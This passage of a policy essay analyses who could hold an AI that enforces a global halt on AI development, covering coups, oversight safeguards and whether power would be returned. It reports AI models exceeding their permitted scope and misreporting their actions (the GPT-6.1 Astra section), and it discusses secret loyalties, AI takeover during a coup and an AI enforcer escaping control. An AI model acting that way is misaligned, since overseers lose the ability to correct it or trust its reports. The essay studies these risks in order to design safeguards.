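| An international body | Slow, and dependent on members for force | Highest, if most states join freely | Moderate, through capture by staff or strong members | Fixed terms soften the change |
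| The AI itself | Fastest | Very low, unless people agreed to it beforehand | Depends on its goals | Nobody succeeds it, so its mistakes may last |

The developer would understand the system best, but Critch expects a company with such a plan to have trouble among its own staff as well as with its rivals. As the team grew, members would know each other less well and begin to suspect that some might defect. Once they had a powerful technology, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves. The chief executive would also have to wonder whether an employee willing to break into other companies might leave with the AI on a thumb drive and use it against their own.

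A government already has courts, soldiers and some authority to use force, at least at home, but people in other countries would have no vote on how it used the AI. Even its own citizens would have to accept that later leaders would control the AI. During a 30-year halt, Americans would hold seven or eight presidential elections, and the people who first entrusted a president with the AI could not know who would win them.

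Two rival states would have strong reasons to watch each other for abuse. But if each kept its own enforcing AI, each would fear having the weaker one, and they would race to improve them. A single shared AI would avoid the race, but both governments would have to trust software that neither had written alone. They would also share an interest in keeping third countries weak.

An international body could represent everyone, as the Baruch Plan's atomic authority was supposed to do. But its AI would have to run in a data centre on some country's territory, and that country's army could seize the data centre in a crisis.

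### A single world authority

A single holder that could stop every AI project on Earth except its own might become a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it controls major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful AI or even a moral code that people everywhere enforced on one another.

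A regime that only halted AI would need much less power than this, since it would not have to collect taxes or draw borders. The draft agreement's council would not be a singleton either, since the US and China could each block it. But whoever held the only advanced AI could probably acquire the remaining powers, because nobody else would be able to resist.

Bostrom argues that a singleton could solve coordination problems, including arms races, that independent states may never solve. It might also prevent a state or elite from using a decisive technological lead to harm everyone else. An authority created before anyone had such a lead might share the benefits more equally than one created by whoever gained the lead.

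The danger is that the authority governs badly. When a single state is badly governed, its people can emigrate, and more successful neighbours may overtake it, intervene or inspire its reformers. None of this could help if the bad government ruled everywhere. Bostrom suggests a good singleton might reduce this danger by preserving a variety of societies within itself. He also thinks a singleton might last forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it prevent every internal challenge.

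An AI halt would make some of these problems worse even if the holder of the enforcing AI never sought wider power. Other countries could not overtake a stagnant or brutal holder in AI, because the halt exists to prevent that.

### An AI that holds itself

An AI could also enforce a halt according to its own built-in goals, without taking orders from anyone. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed something close to this, an "AI Nanny" that would protect humanity from dangerous technology while people worked out how to create much more intelligent AI safely. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, gives a rough list of the properties it would need. Most of them would cause difficulties if the Nanny's job were to enforce a halt:

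| Property | Difficulty in enforcing a halt |
|---|---|
| Intelligence about as far above humans as humans are above apes | People might not understand its decisions well enough to check them |
| Links to worldwide surveillance | Anyone who gained control of it could watch everyone |
| Control of many robots, factories and vehicles | It could use force without human help |
| Explicit goals, which it pursues rationally | Developers cannot write goals directly into today's models |
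| Strong reluctance to change its goals | It would preserve its designers' mistakes too |
| Strong reluctance to change its intelligence rapidly | A covert project might overtake it |
| A duty to prevent technology that threatens its other goals | It might count an off-switch as such a technology |
| Strong reluctance to do what a strong majority would oppose if they knew | It has to guess what people would think, and minorities get no protection |
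| Openness to thoughtful suggestions that it has misread its goals | It decides which suggestions are thoughtful |
| A duty to help end disease, involuntary death and scarcity | Its mandate goes far beyond AI |

The Nanny would also have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. In his later academic paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), Goertzel allowed for a version that would hold back such an AI forever.

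Goertzel did not like the idea much. He called himself a rebel who hated bosses, and compared the Nanny to government, which he found offensive but thought human nature made necessary. He saw no reason for the Nanny to become greedy, because the saying that power corrupts describes human psychology rather than intelligent systems in general. That is fair, but an AI without greed could still misuse power if its designers specified its goals badly. Goertzel admitted that this was a tough problem with no perfect solution. The Nanny might even misinterpret an instruction to consider whether it was misinterpreting its instructions.

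His confidence also depended on building the Nanny from software with explicitly written goals. He conceded that the task might be harder with an AI that closely copied the brain, if its designers poorly understood how it worked. Today's language models do not copy the brain closely, but their developers have a similar problem because, as Scher and colleagues point out, nobody can adjust a model's weights by hand to give it a particular goal.

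*Nanny AI*, a short reference article, reports Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's suggestion that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a Friendly AI, one that reliably acts in humanity's interests. If they are right, an AI could safely enforce the halt without human control only after researchers had done most of the work that the halt was meant to allow time for. Goertzel thought a Nanny would be much easier to build, because a Friendly AI would have to keep its goals while radically redesigning itself. An AI that stays roughly the same should be easier to test, but if it controlled the world's robots, people would have little chance to correct a mistake that the tests had missed.

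The Nanny would still need a human holder at the beginning. Goertzel accepted that either one party would have to install it without asking permission, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do now. Whoever installed it would choose its goals, and everyone else would be subject to them.

### The governing bodies in the draft agreement

The draft agreement comes closest to having rival states hold power together. It has no enforcing AI, but its two governing bodies would be the Executive Council of the US and China and an inspectorate called the Coalition Technical Body. These bodies would decide who could train models, whose chips to inspect and when to call for sanctions.

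The Council sets policy and appoints the Technical Body's director-general for a four-year term, renewable once. It can also recall the director-general. But every proactive Council decision requires consensus, so either government could apparently stop the other from removing a director-general. Either could also leave the post empty by refusing every candidate.

The director-general can create and disband the technical divisions, which cover matters such as chip tracking, research controls and legal compliance. The Technical Body must pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to both the US and China, and each also runs its own verification effort, so neither would have to rely on the director-general's honesty. The two governments would also get a detailed picture of every other member's data centres, while other members have no equivalent right to the information.

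Those other members would have little formal power. The Council may invite some of them to its deliberations and share sensitive information with them, but they would not vote. They can recommend amendments, which the Council must consider but need not adopt. Amendments take effect once the Council's members agree, and no one else has to ratify them. All members may attend a review conference every three years, but the draft gives the conference no power to overrule the Council.

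Scher and colleagues defend this concentration partly because changes could be made faster if fewer governments had to agree to them. They expect that other powerful states might join the Council later, each presumably with a veto. They also have to account for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but might not be able to sign. They model its participation on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Taiwan follows without being a member. The IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under a separate agreement with Taiwan and the US.

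The two governments with the most power to enforce the halt would also be best able to end it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might weigh the risk that a covert project will build superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. Any party with its own enforcing AI would face the same temptation and be closer to building superintelligence.

### How a holder could seize power

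In *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine how one person or a small group could take over a country using AI that surpasses top human experts at skills such as planning, cyberattack and weapons development. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy. People in these jobs would also be the most likely to hold an enforcing AI.

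*AI-enabled coups* observes that to stay in power, even dictators currently need soldiers who will fire and officials who will carry out orders. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* explains that this dependence restrains a president because soldiers and civil servants have different values and a duty to obey the law, and can go to prison for breaking it. An AI built for complete obedience would not fear prison or have a crisis of conscience, and many copies of it could act together while hiding the evidence.

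Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could make a coup easier. One is that leaders could replace human staff with AI that is loyal only to them. During a halt, a president might use such AI to raid an opposition newspaper on the pretext that it was hiding chips, which human inspectors and troops would refuse to do. Another is that somebody could give an AI a secret loyalty that its users cannot easily detect. If an engineer did this to an enforcing AI, someone other than its official holder might control it, and replacing the official holder would not change that.

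The last danger is that a few people gain exclusive access to AI capabilities useful for a coup. Without a halt, this might happen because one project pulls ahead of its competitors or because its leaders keep the best systems to themselves. A halt that gave the enforcing AI to a single holder would create exclusive access deliberately.

Some of the recommended safeguards would be difficult to apply if a single AI enforced the halt. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to share frontier systems with several stakeholders, and governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers, but there would be no other suppliers. Several governments could share the enforcing AI, though a secret loyalty in it would affect them all.

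A human coup could also help an AI take power. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that plotters would have to trust the AI to seize control and could not easily have people supervise it at the same time. If the AI was misaligned, this would be its best opportunity to take over. The holder's grab for power could therefore cause the AI takeover that supporters might expect a strong ruler to prevent.

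### A narrow mandate

A written mandate could limit the enforcing AI to finding, reporting and perhaps disabling undeclared chips. It would forbid the holder from using the AI against tax evaders, protesters or foreign competitors in other industries. The mandate would give staff a clear reason to refuse improper orders and give courts a rule to enforce.

But the limits would be hard to write. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to exclude harmless programs such as spellcheckers. A narrower definition might encourage researchers to look for kinds of AI that it missed. LawAI points out a related problem with instructing an AI to obey the law. Laws always have gaps, and a clever AI could exploit them without breaking the law. The holder could also exploit gaps in the limits, for example by declaring that a rival politician's computers might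 contain illegal weights.

### Consent from several parties

Requiring several parties to approve each use of force would stop a single leader from acting alone. It would also make some justified responses fail. Suppose that each party would approve an abusive action 10 per cent of the time and a justified one 90 per cent of the time, and that they decide independently:

| Approvals required | Abusive action goes ahead | Justified action goes ahead |
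|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 2 of 2 | 1% | 81% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 99% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 59% |

On these invented numbers, requiring three approvals out of five is better than requiring two out of two in both respects. This result depends heavily on the parties deciding independently. If the five were close allies who always followed the strongest among them, they would be no safer than one. The US and China disagree about so much that approval from both might be a better safeguard than approval from five friendly governments. But neither would be likely to approve action against itself, so requiring both to approve would work mainly for action against projects in other countries.

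The rule also has to be physically hard to bypass. If one party runs the data centre and employs the engineers, it may be able to use the AI without the others' agreement.

### Audits and public records

Outside auditors could test the enforcing AI for secret loyalties, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, and compare what it did with what its mandate allowed. The tests would be most useful before the holder first switched it on. Each later update could introduce something the auditors had not seen, so they would have to keep auditing it.

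The halt would make the auditors' work harder. They would be examining the most advanced AI in the world with no comparable system to study elsewhere, and any AI they used to help them would be weaker. They would also depend on the holder for access, and a holder who wanted to hide something could refuse it on security grounds. The security concern would often be real, since auditors who learned how the AI detects covert projects could leak the method.

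Public records would let more people look for abuse. A single auditor might not notice that inspectors mostly raided companies owned by the president's opponents, but journalists with a list of raids probably would. In the discussion under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, the commenter who knew hardware security asked where an automatic shutdown system would send its logs and whether it would produce a summary for people to review. A regime would need good answers to both questions, because anyone who could edit the logs could hide abuse.

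Openness has the same drawback here as in research, because a covert project could read the records and learn where nobody was looking. Publishing them after a delay would help but would come too late to stop a coup. The draft agreement allows the director-general to publish details of the Technical Body's model tests if this may reduce the risk of human extinction. It does not require publication, so a director-general who was protecting one of the major governments could withhold the details.

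### Approval by a legislature

A legislature could bar the executive from using an enforcing AI until the legislature had examined that particular system. LawAI proposes such a procedure for high-risk government AI in the US. It would cover criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and domestic military operations, all of which might be part of enforcing a halt, though the proposal is not about halts.

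Congress would ban AI from the listed uses by default, while allowing development, testing and most narrow AI. To get an exception, the president would send Congress a description of the system and its safeguards, the test results, and a statement of who could use it and for what purposes. Congress could demand changes before approving that deployment by an ordinary law, and the ban would still apply to every other system. Officials and suppliers who deliberately broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties.

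The procedure resembles the Senate's hearings for senior officials. LawAI argues that if a few AI systems do most of a department's work, their design matters at least as much as who runs the department. Lawmakers could also judge a particular system's "character", which they could not define in a general law. A new congressional office would advise them, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties.

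An obvious objection to relying on Congress for oversight is that it is divided and knows little about AI. LawAI considers this a reasonable worry but thinks automating the executive without stronger oversight would be disastrous. The worry is more serious for a halt, because if approval expired during a budget fight, covert projects could take advantage of the gap.

Leaving out the expiry date would be worse. Congress could revoke an indefinite permission only with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. With an expiry date, a president who abused the AI would need a majority in Congress to renew the permission. Congress could allow a short automatic extension so that enforcement did not stop overnight.

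A majority in Congress loyal to the president might still approve almost anything. Congress also represents only Americans, so other countries would have to hope that American lawmakers cared what the AI did abroad.

### Voting rules and vetoes

Voting rules decide who controls the halt's policies, budget and senior appointments. A government with a veto can stop the others from turning the regime against it, but it can also use the veto to shield its own violations, as the veto over inspections in the draft agreement allows.

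Vetoes for the US and China would not prevent an abuse that both countries want. They might agree to exempt their own military laboratories, or to keep restrictions on other countries after the danger had passed. Requiring a majority of the other members to approve exemptions would make this harder. That majority could also approve the director-general, who would then owe the job to more than two governments. But the US and China might refuse to join on those terms, and no halt could work without them.

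### Alarms that nobody wants to believe

Even if every check worked, someone would have to act on the results. One critic of *AI 2040* argues that a person must always interpret the evidence its elaborate monitoring produces. For example, an official would have to decide whether missing computing time is an accounting error or the first sign of a covert project. The threat of losing data centres may discourage deliberate cheating, but it does not stop people from interpreting ambiguous evidence to suit themselves.

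The AI Futures Project itself imagines such failures in an appendix on how the plan could go wrong. Regulators defer too much to the companies they oversee, decision-makers approve new systems because they are biased towards their own success, and one leader decides it is time to race ahead. The people responsible receive warnings but find reasons to ignore them.

The critic wants everyone with power over AI to adopt a public standard of conduct that includes telling the truth even when it hurts them and repairing the harm they cause. This seems too weak to do much alone, because people who explain away an alarm often believe their explanation and so aren't lying.

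Settling some responses in advance would probably help more. If brief suspensions of suspected sites were automatic, an official who wanted to make an exception would have to sign a written reason. Alarms should also go to people with different interests. The draft agreement does this fairly well by giving the US and China the same information, so that bad news about an American company, which an American official may be reluctant to believe, also reaches a Chinese official who has no such reluctance. Sending both governments the same alarm will not help when both would rather not know, as was true of the Allies in 1926.

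### Whether the AI would stay within its mandate

The enforcing AI might exceed its authority even if everyone involved were honest. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that the model tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first, and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

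The same model had become better at finishing difficult work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems said it is difficult to balance keeping an AI within its permitted scope with letting it push through obstacles. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, the earlier GPT-6 Astra sometimes recognised that an action was out of scope and took it anyway.

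This trade-off would be especially awkward for an enforcing AI, which would have to be persistent because its targets would be trying to hide. A trail of hidden chips might lead it to the computers of a country that had not consented to a search. The AI might lose the trail if it stopped to ask, but it might start an international crisis if it carried on. Inaccurate reports would be worse, because the auditors, the legislature and the holder would all depend partly on the AI's account of what it had done.

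Human supervisors might also be too slow. In the September incident that led OpenAI to pause training, monitoring software raised an alert within minutes, but the company took a few hours to stop the affected run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. An enforcing AI that could disable data centres or launch attacks might do a lot of damage in that time.

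These cases do not show that every advanced AI will exceed its authority. The UK tests left out some of OpenAI's normal safeguards, and the model may have suspected it was in a simulation. None of these models was built to enforce a halt, and OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before releasing it. But OpenAI could shelve the model because its customers still had older ones. A holder that found the same faults in an improved enforcing AI could also go back to the previous version, but a covert project might by then have learned to evade it. The holder would then have to choose between the old version, which might miss the project, and the new one, which might not obey.

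## Whether control would be returned

The ban on AI development and the power of whoever enforces it could end separately. The enforcer could lift the ban but keep its power, for example by restarting development in its own laboratories while keeping everyone else's chips under guard. It could also pass the AI it uses to enforce the ban to an elected successor or an international body, giving up its power while the ban stayed in place. Discussions of how a halt would end are mostly about the ban, but people other than the enforcer may care more about whether it gives up its power.

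### How the ban might end

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has no end date. Their accompanying explanation lists conditions that "may" justify lifting the restrictions: a years-long record of solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project that develops AI cautiously. Leaders could add conditions on unemployment or concentration of power.

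The Executive Council would apparently judge whether these conditions had been met, and its consensus rule would keep the ban in place if either the US or China thought they had not. Scher and colleagues see this rule as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the agreement. But it would also let a government that expected to lose the next AI race prolong the halt indefinitely by never agreeing that the conditions had been met.

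Even an honest judge would have trouble deciding whether these conditions had been met. During a halt, researchers could build a track record only on systems no more capable than the halt allowed, and methods that worked on those might fail on superintelligence. Many of the experts whose consensus counted would work for the regime or need its permission to do research. Whoever ran the monitored project would control the most advanced AI in the world, so meeting that condition could put someone new in control. A 2025 public statement, which Scher and colleagues cite, calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in", which experts cannot provide by themselves.

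Plan A in *AI 2040* follows a rough timetable instead, with a pause in the mid-2030s and a restart around 2040. In Axios' *First look* (2026), co-author Thomas Larsen said development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", rather than one year. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan does not wait much longer because treaties break down. The START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Hidden chips and cheaper training also make a halt more fragile over time. Meanwhile, the world remains exposed to other dangers that aligned AI might prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

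Plan A would not return control to the people who had it before. Once researchers are very certain that the AI systems are fully aligned, governments would give them the final say over what Astral Codex Ten calls the sovereignty layer, which includes nuclear weapons. Presidents would still make everyday policy, but an AI could refuse to launch missiles for a leader attempting a coup. The systems could then delay superintelligence until 2100 if they thought they needed the time. If the researchers were wrong about alignment, people might have no way to take the power back.

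Plan S would stop frontier development first and use the next several years to work out how to resume. The AI Futures Project expects that even a well-implemented Plan S would plausibly collapse into another dangerous race within a decade or so. It says people should prefer Plan S if they think that the US–China deal would be stable and that building more capable AI early would add more danger than it removed. A commenter on the project's announcement who had worked on the scenario thought that heavy limits on chip supply could by themselves gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

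Another participant wanted to use a long halt to make people more intelligent, so that wiser generations could decide what to do about AI. A member of the project replied that the world's IQ was very unlikely to rise by three standard deviations (45 points), even after 60 years. If he is right, a halt that waited for more intelligent people would need to last longer than most arms control treaties have. He also worried that such people might simply race faster.

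Goertzel's AI Nanny would pass control to another AI, not back to people. Its deadline is 200 years away, so the people who agreed to install it would probably not live to see whether it complied.

The philosophers Toby Ord (*The Precipice*, 2020) and William MacAskill (*What We Owe the Future*, 2022) describe a "long reflection" with no set end date. Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and similar disasters, then take as long as it needed to work out what sort of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill recognises the paradox that keeping the future open might require locking in some institutions. The economist Robin Hanson has objected that preventing all irreversible change would take a powerful world government. That government would also have a say in whether humanity had reflected enough.

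### Why a holder might not let go

If the holder of the enforcing AI stepped down, the next holder could use it against their predecessor or prosecute them for what they did during the halt. General Augusto Pinochet's experience in Chile would give a holder reason to worry about this. His 1980 constitution required a vote in 1988 on whether he should have another eight years as president, and he lost. He left office in 1990 but kept command of the army until 1998, and British police arrested him in London that October.

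Pinochet accepted the result partly because he had to. The head of the air force publicly acknowledged the defeat on the night of the vote, and the other commanders refused to give Pinochet extra powers. If an AI did most of an army's work, whoever controlled it would need far fewer commanders.

Fear of a successor can also lead a government to destroy a weapon. South Africa's white-minority government dismantled its six nuclear bombs before majority rule, and some observers suspect that it did not want its successors to inherit them. A holder who destroyed the enforcing AI for that reason would give up power but might leave the ban unenforced.

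An authority that honestly intended to give up control might still keep it, because nobody could be sure that the danger had passed. Years without a covert project might mean that nobody wanted to build one, or that potential builders were waiting for enforcement to weaken. Giving up control too early could kill everyone, and the authority would be to blame. The harm from keeping it too long, such as cures that nobody discovered, would be much harder to see. The authority would therefore tend to seek repeated extensions.

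Power would also bring benefits unrelated to safety. The holder could get favourable trade terms from countries that depended on its protection, and thousands of inspectors and contractors would owe it their jobs.

### What happened to emergency powers

The Roman Republic had a system for giving one person great power and getting it back. In a crisis, a consul appointed a dictator to carry out a specific task, such as winning a war, for no more than six months. Dozens of dictators served between about 500 and 202 BC, and according to the surviving accounts, they routinely stepped down, often early. Romans wrote most of these accounts centuries later and may have embellished them, but the office clearly worked for a long time.

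The six-month limit on Roman dictators worked while the dictator was one aristocrat among many and commanded citizens who expected to go home. By the first century BC, generals had armies that depended on them for pay and land. Sulla marched on Rome and became dictator in 82 BC without a time limit, although he later resigned. Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. The limit had depended on the dictator having no force of his own that could outlast his term, and an enforcing AI would be such a force.

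In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that American government grows in a crisis and then shrinks, but not to the size it would otherwise have been. He examined the two world wars and the Great Depression, and paid as much attention to laws and public attitudes as to spending. A 1917 law on trade with wartime enemies gave President Roosevelt his legal basis for closing the banks in 1933. This "ratchet" is hard to prove, since nobody knows how government would have grown without the crises. The US government also shrank a great deal after 1945, when it sent millions of soldiers home and soon abolished most rationing and price controls. But the threat of a covert AI project might not have an obvious end, as the war did.

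Using data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney found in *Autocratization by Decree* (2021) that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to erode during a state of emergency than at other times. This does not prove that emergencies cause the erosion, because leaders who already want more power may declare emergencies to get it, and the crises themselves may do damage. But the finding suggests that the risk is real even in countries with courts and elections.

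Expiry dates on government powers have a mixed record. Under American law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Some of the remaining powers lapsed in 2020. France ended a two-year state of emergency in 2017, but only after parliament had moved several of its police powers into ordinary law.

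The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a closer parallel to a halt. Its members agreed to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, and in 1995 they made it permanent. That was probably good for controlling the spread of nuclear weapons. But it also meant that states without nuclear weapons could no longer press the five recognised nuclear powers to disarm by threatening to let the treaty expire. Those powers had promised to pursue disarmament and still had their arsenals.

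### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, the US was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activities, starting with uranium mining, and would license and inspect the rest.

Under Baruch's plan, countries would first agree on a system of control, get it working effectively and establish punishments for violations. The US would, only after that, stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the authority its full technical knowledge. Baruch also insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto a violator's punishment.

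The Soviet Union objected that it would have to open its territory to inspectors while the Americans kept their bombs. Its representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and work out controls separately. He also refused to give up the veto, which protected the Soviet Union in the United Nations, where the US could usually count on a majority.

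The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan that December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan failed without Soviet consent. It might have failed even on better terms, because Stalin was already building his own bomb, which his scientists tested in 1949. Truman had also told Baruch that the US should not throw away its gun until it was sure that nobody else could arm.

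The holder of an enforcing AI would face much the same dispute over who should move first. It would want proof that nobody could restart AI development before it gave up the means of stopping them, while everyone else would want proof that it would give up control. Small matching steps might help. For example, each time a country opened a group of sites, the holder could give an international body control of some of the enforcing AI's chips. The last step would still require the holder to trust the others, because it could no longer stop them by itself.

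### Whether AI could make the holder's power permanent

Governments with emergency powers have so far been run by people, who die, quarrel and change their minds. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at all kinds of mental work, could remove these sources of change.

An institution would first record its goals digitally and keep several copies, so that it could use the intact copies to correct a corrupted one. Suppose it kept three copies of each binary digit, and each copy had a one-in-a-million chance of changing between checks. Taking the majority value would give the wrong digit only if at least two copies had changed, which would happen about three times in a trillion checks. More copies would reduce the risk further.

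The meaning of a written rule can change even if its text doesn't, as when new judges interpret a constitution. To prevent this, the institution could store an AGI that understood the rule's original intention and start a fresh copy to rule on each dispute, so that years of experience could not change its judgment. AGIs would also do the work of soldiers and officials and check one another for disloyalty. If the institution had overwhelming military and economic power and kept copies in many places, rebels and natural disasters would be unlikely to destroy it. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that it could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

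They argue only that this would be technically feasible, and don't predict that it will happen. Its feasibility depends on somebody being able to align AGI with the institution's goals. They also acknowledge that people seem to store their values as a tangle of habits and intuitions. If AGIs do the same, new experiences might change their values. Resetting them to an earlier state would prevent this, but an AGI judge that never learned anything might handle new situations badly.

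One reader doubted that an institution could stop the kind of thinking that changes values without also slowing technological progress, since using a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. That slowdown could weaken an institution that had competitors, but it would matter much less during a halt in which nobody else was allowed to catch up.

Holden Karnofsky made a similar argument about societies that stay stable for billions of years, as part of his case that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls this argument one of the weakest parts of that case, because his treatment of it was "pretty hand-wavy" and no detailed technical report supported it.

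A halt might prevent everyone, including whoever enforces it, from developing the technology needed to keep power indefinitely. The danger is greatest if the enforcer keeps improving the AI it uses for enforcement while the ban applies to everyone else. Such control would matter even if it were temporary, since a government that nobody could remove for 50 years would outlast most of the adults who had agreed to it.

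### The cost of waiting

A halt that lasted too long could also lead to avoidable deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 62 million people die each year, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing.

His simplest model gives the average person another 40 years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, the life expectancy of someone who always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it increases life expectancy when:

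*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. The comparison is only between launching now and never launching. Waiting for safer methods may be better than either, and Bostrom does not conclude that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable.

When he allows for waiting, the best delay is usually less than ten years. It depends on how quickly safety work reduces the risk. For a starting risk of 50 per cent, his basic assumptions give the following results:

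| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9 years | 19% |
| 50% | 4 years | 3% |
| 90% | 20 months | 1% |

The top row is the strangest. If safety research is barely working, the model recommends launching immediately, because people would die while waiting for very little improvement. (With a much higher starting risk, it would recommend waiting for decades or never launching.)

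The model probably overstates the harm of waiting. Its death rate is one person in 40 each year, about three times the real rate, which is lower because many people alive today are young. At a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, waiting another year is worthwhile in the model only if it cuts the risk by about 1.9 percentage points. With the real death rate, a cut of about half a point would be enough.

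Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study an actual AGI, so he often favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. A halt before AGI would keep that research slow. Plan A rests on similar reasoning, but Scher and colleagues would consider this approach a gamble, since the AGI being studied might escape control.

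In another version of the model, the launch date depends on safety tests. The simulated tests are good at identifying a terrible system but usually cannot distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. Real tests used to decide when to end a halt might have the same weakness. Bostrom notes that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

Even people who agreed on the risks would disagree about how long to wait. Someone who is old or seriously ill has more to gain from an early launch than someone young and healthy. An elderly ruler who controlled the enforcing AI might therefore have a personal reason to end the ban too soon, even with no wish to give up power.

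*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only the interests of people alive today. According to the version posted online, Bostrom had planned to cover the effect on future generations but left it out for length. In 2003 he showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely and future people counted too. In the online discussion of the paper, a critic feared that people would quote it as vague support for going faster. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that its narrow moral view was the correct one. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads it as a case for speeding up AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

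These objections seem strong enough to rule out using the model to set a date, but the model does show that a holder cannot assume another decade of delay has no downside. The model also assumes that everyone would benefit from a successful launch, but that would depend on whether the holder shared what the new AI made possible.

### Binding a holder in advance

Scher and colleagues suggest off-switches, chip licences and data centres in third countries as ways to deter states from leaving their proposed agreement. These measures could also restrain the holder of an enforcing AI. Constitutional law and Goertzel's proposal offer further restraints.

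| Device | How it would bind the holder | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The holder loses its authority unless others vote to renew it | Renewal becomes routine, as with American emergencies |
| Shared chip licences | The enforcing AI stops unless several governments keep approving it | The holder secretly makes chips without the locks |
| Off-switches held by others | Another government can disable the AI permanently | The holder removes the switch, or others are afraid to use it |
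| Data centre in a third country | The host can seize or destroy the AI's chips | The holder copies the weights elsewhere or invades the host |
| Independent exit panel | People without the holder's power decide when the danger has passed | The holder controls their evidence or appointments |
| Amnesty for the holder | Stepping down becomes safer | A later government cancels it, or another country ignores it |
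| Handover date in the AI's goals | The AI refuses to serve the holder after that date | Whoever updates the AI removes the goal |

An expiry date would be stronger if the holder's chips also stopped working when it passed. American presidents can extend a national emergency by signing a notice, but a holder whose chips needed new approval every month would have to persuade the other governments each time. Those governments would need to decide separately and keep their parts of the approval key out of the holder's reach.

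Switching off the enforcing AI could end the ban along with the holder's power. A covert project might bribe one government to withhold its approval so that the ban would end. Licensing the AI's functions separately would therefore be safer. If the holder's mandate ran out, the AI could lose its ability to disable data centres or direct attacks, but continue to look for hidden chips and send what it found to several governments. Those governments could then enforce the ban themselves until they agreed on a new holder.

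All of this would be much easier to arrange before the holder had the AI. Governments negotiating a halt could refuse to supply chips or admit inspectors until engineers had installed the locks and each government had tested them. A group that imposed a halt by surprise would have to bind itself, at a time when nobody could force it to. Its best opportunity would probably be in the first weeks, while it still needed other people's electricity, staff and police. If it waited until its AI could replace them, nobody would be able to hold it to a promise to step down.
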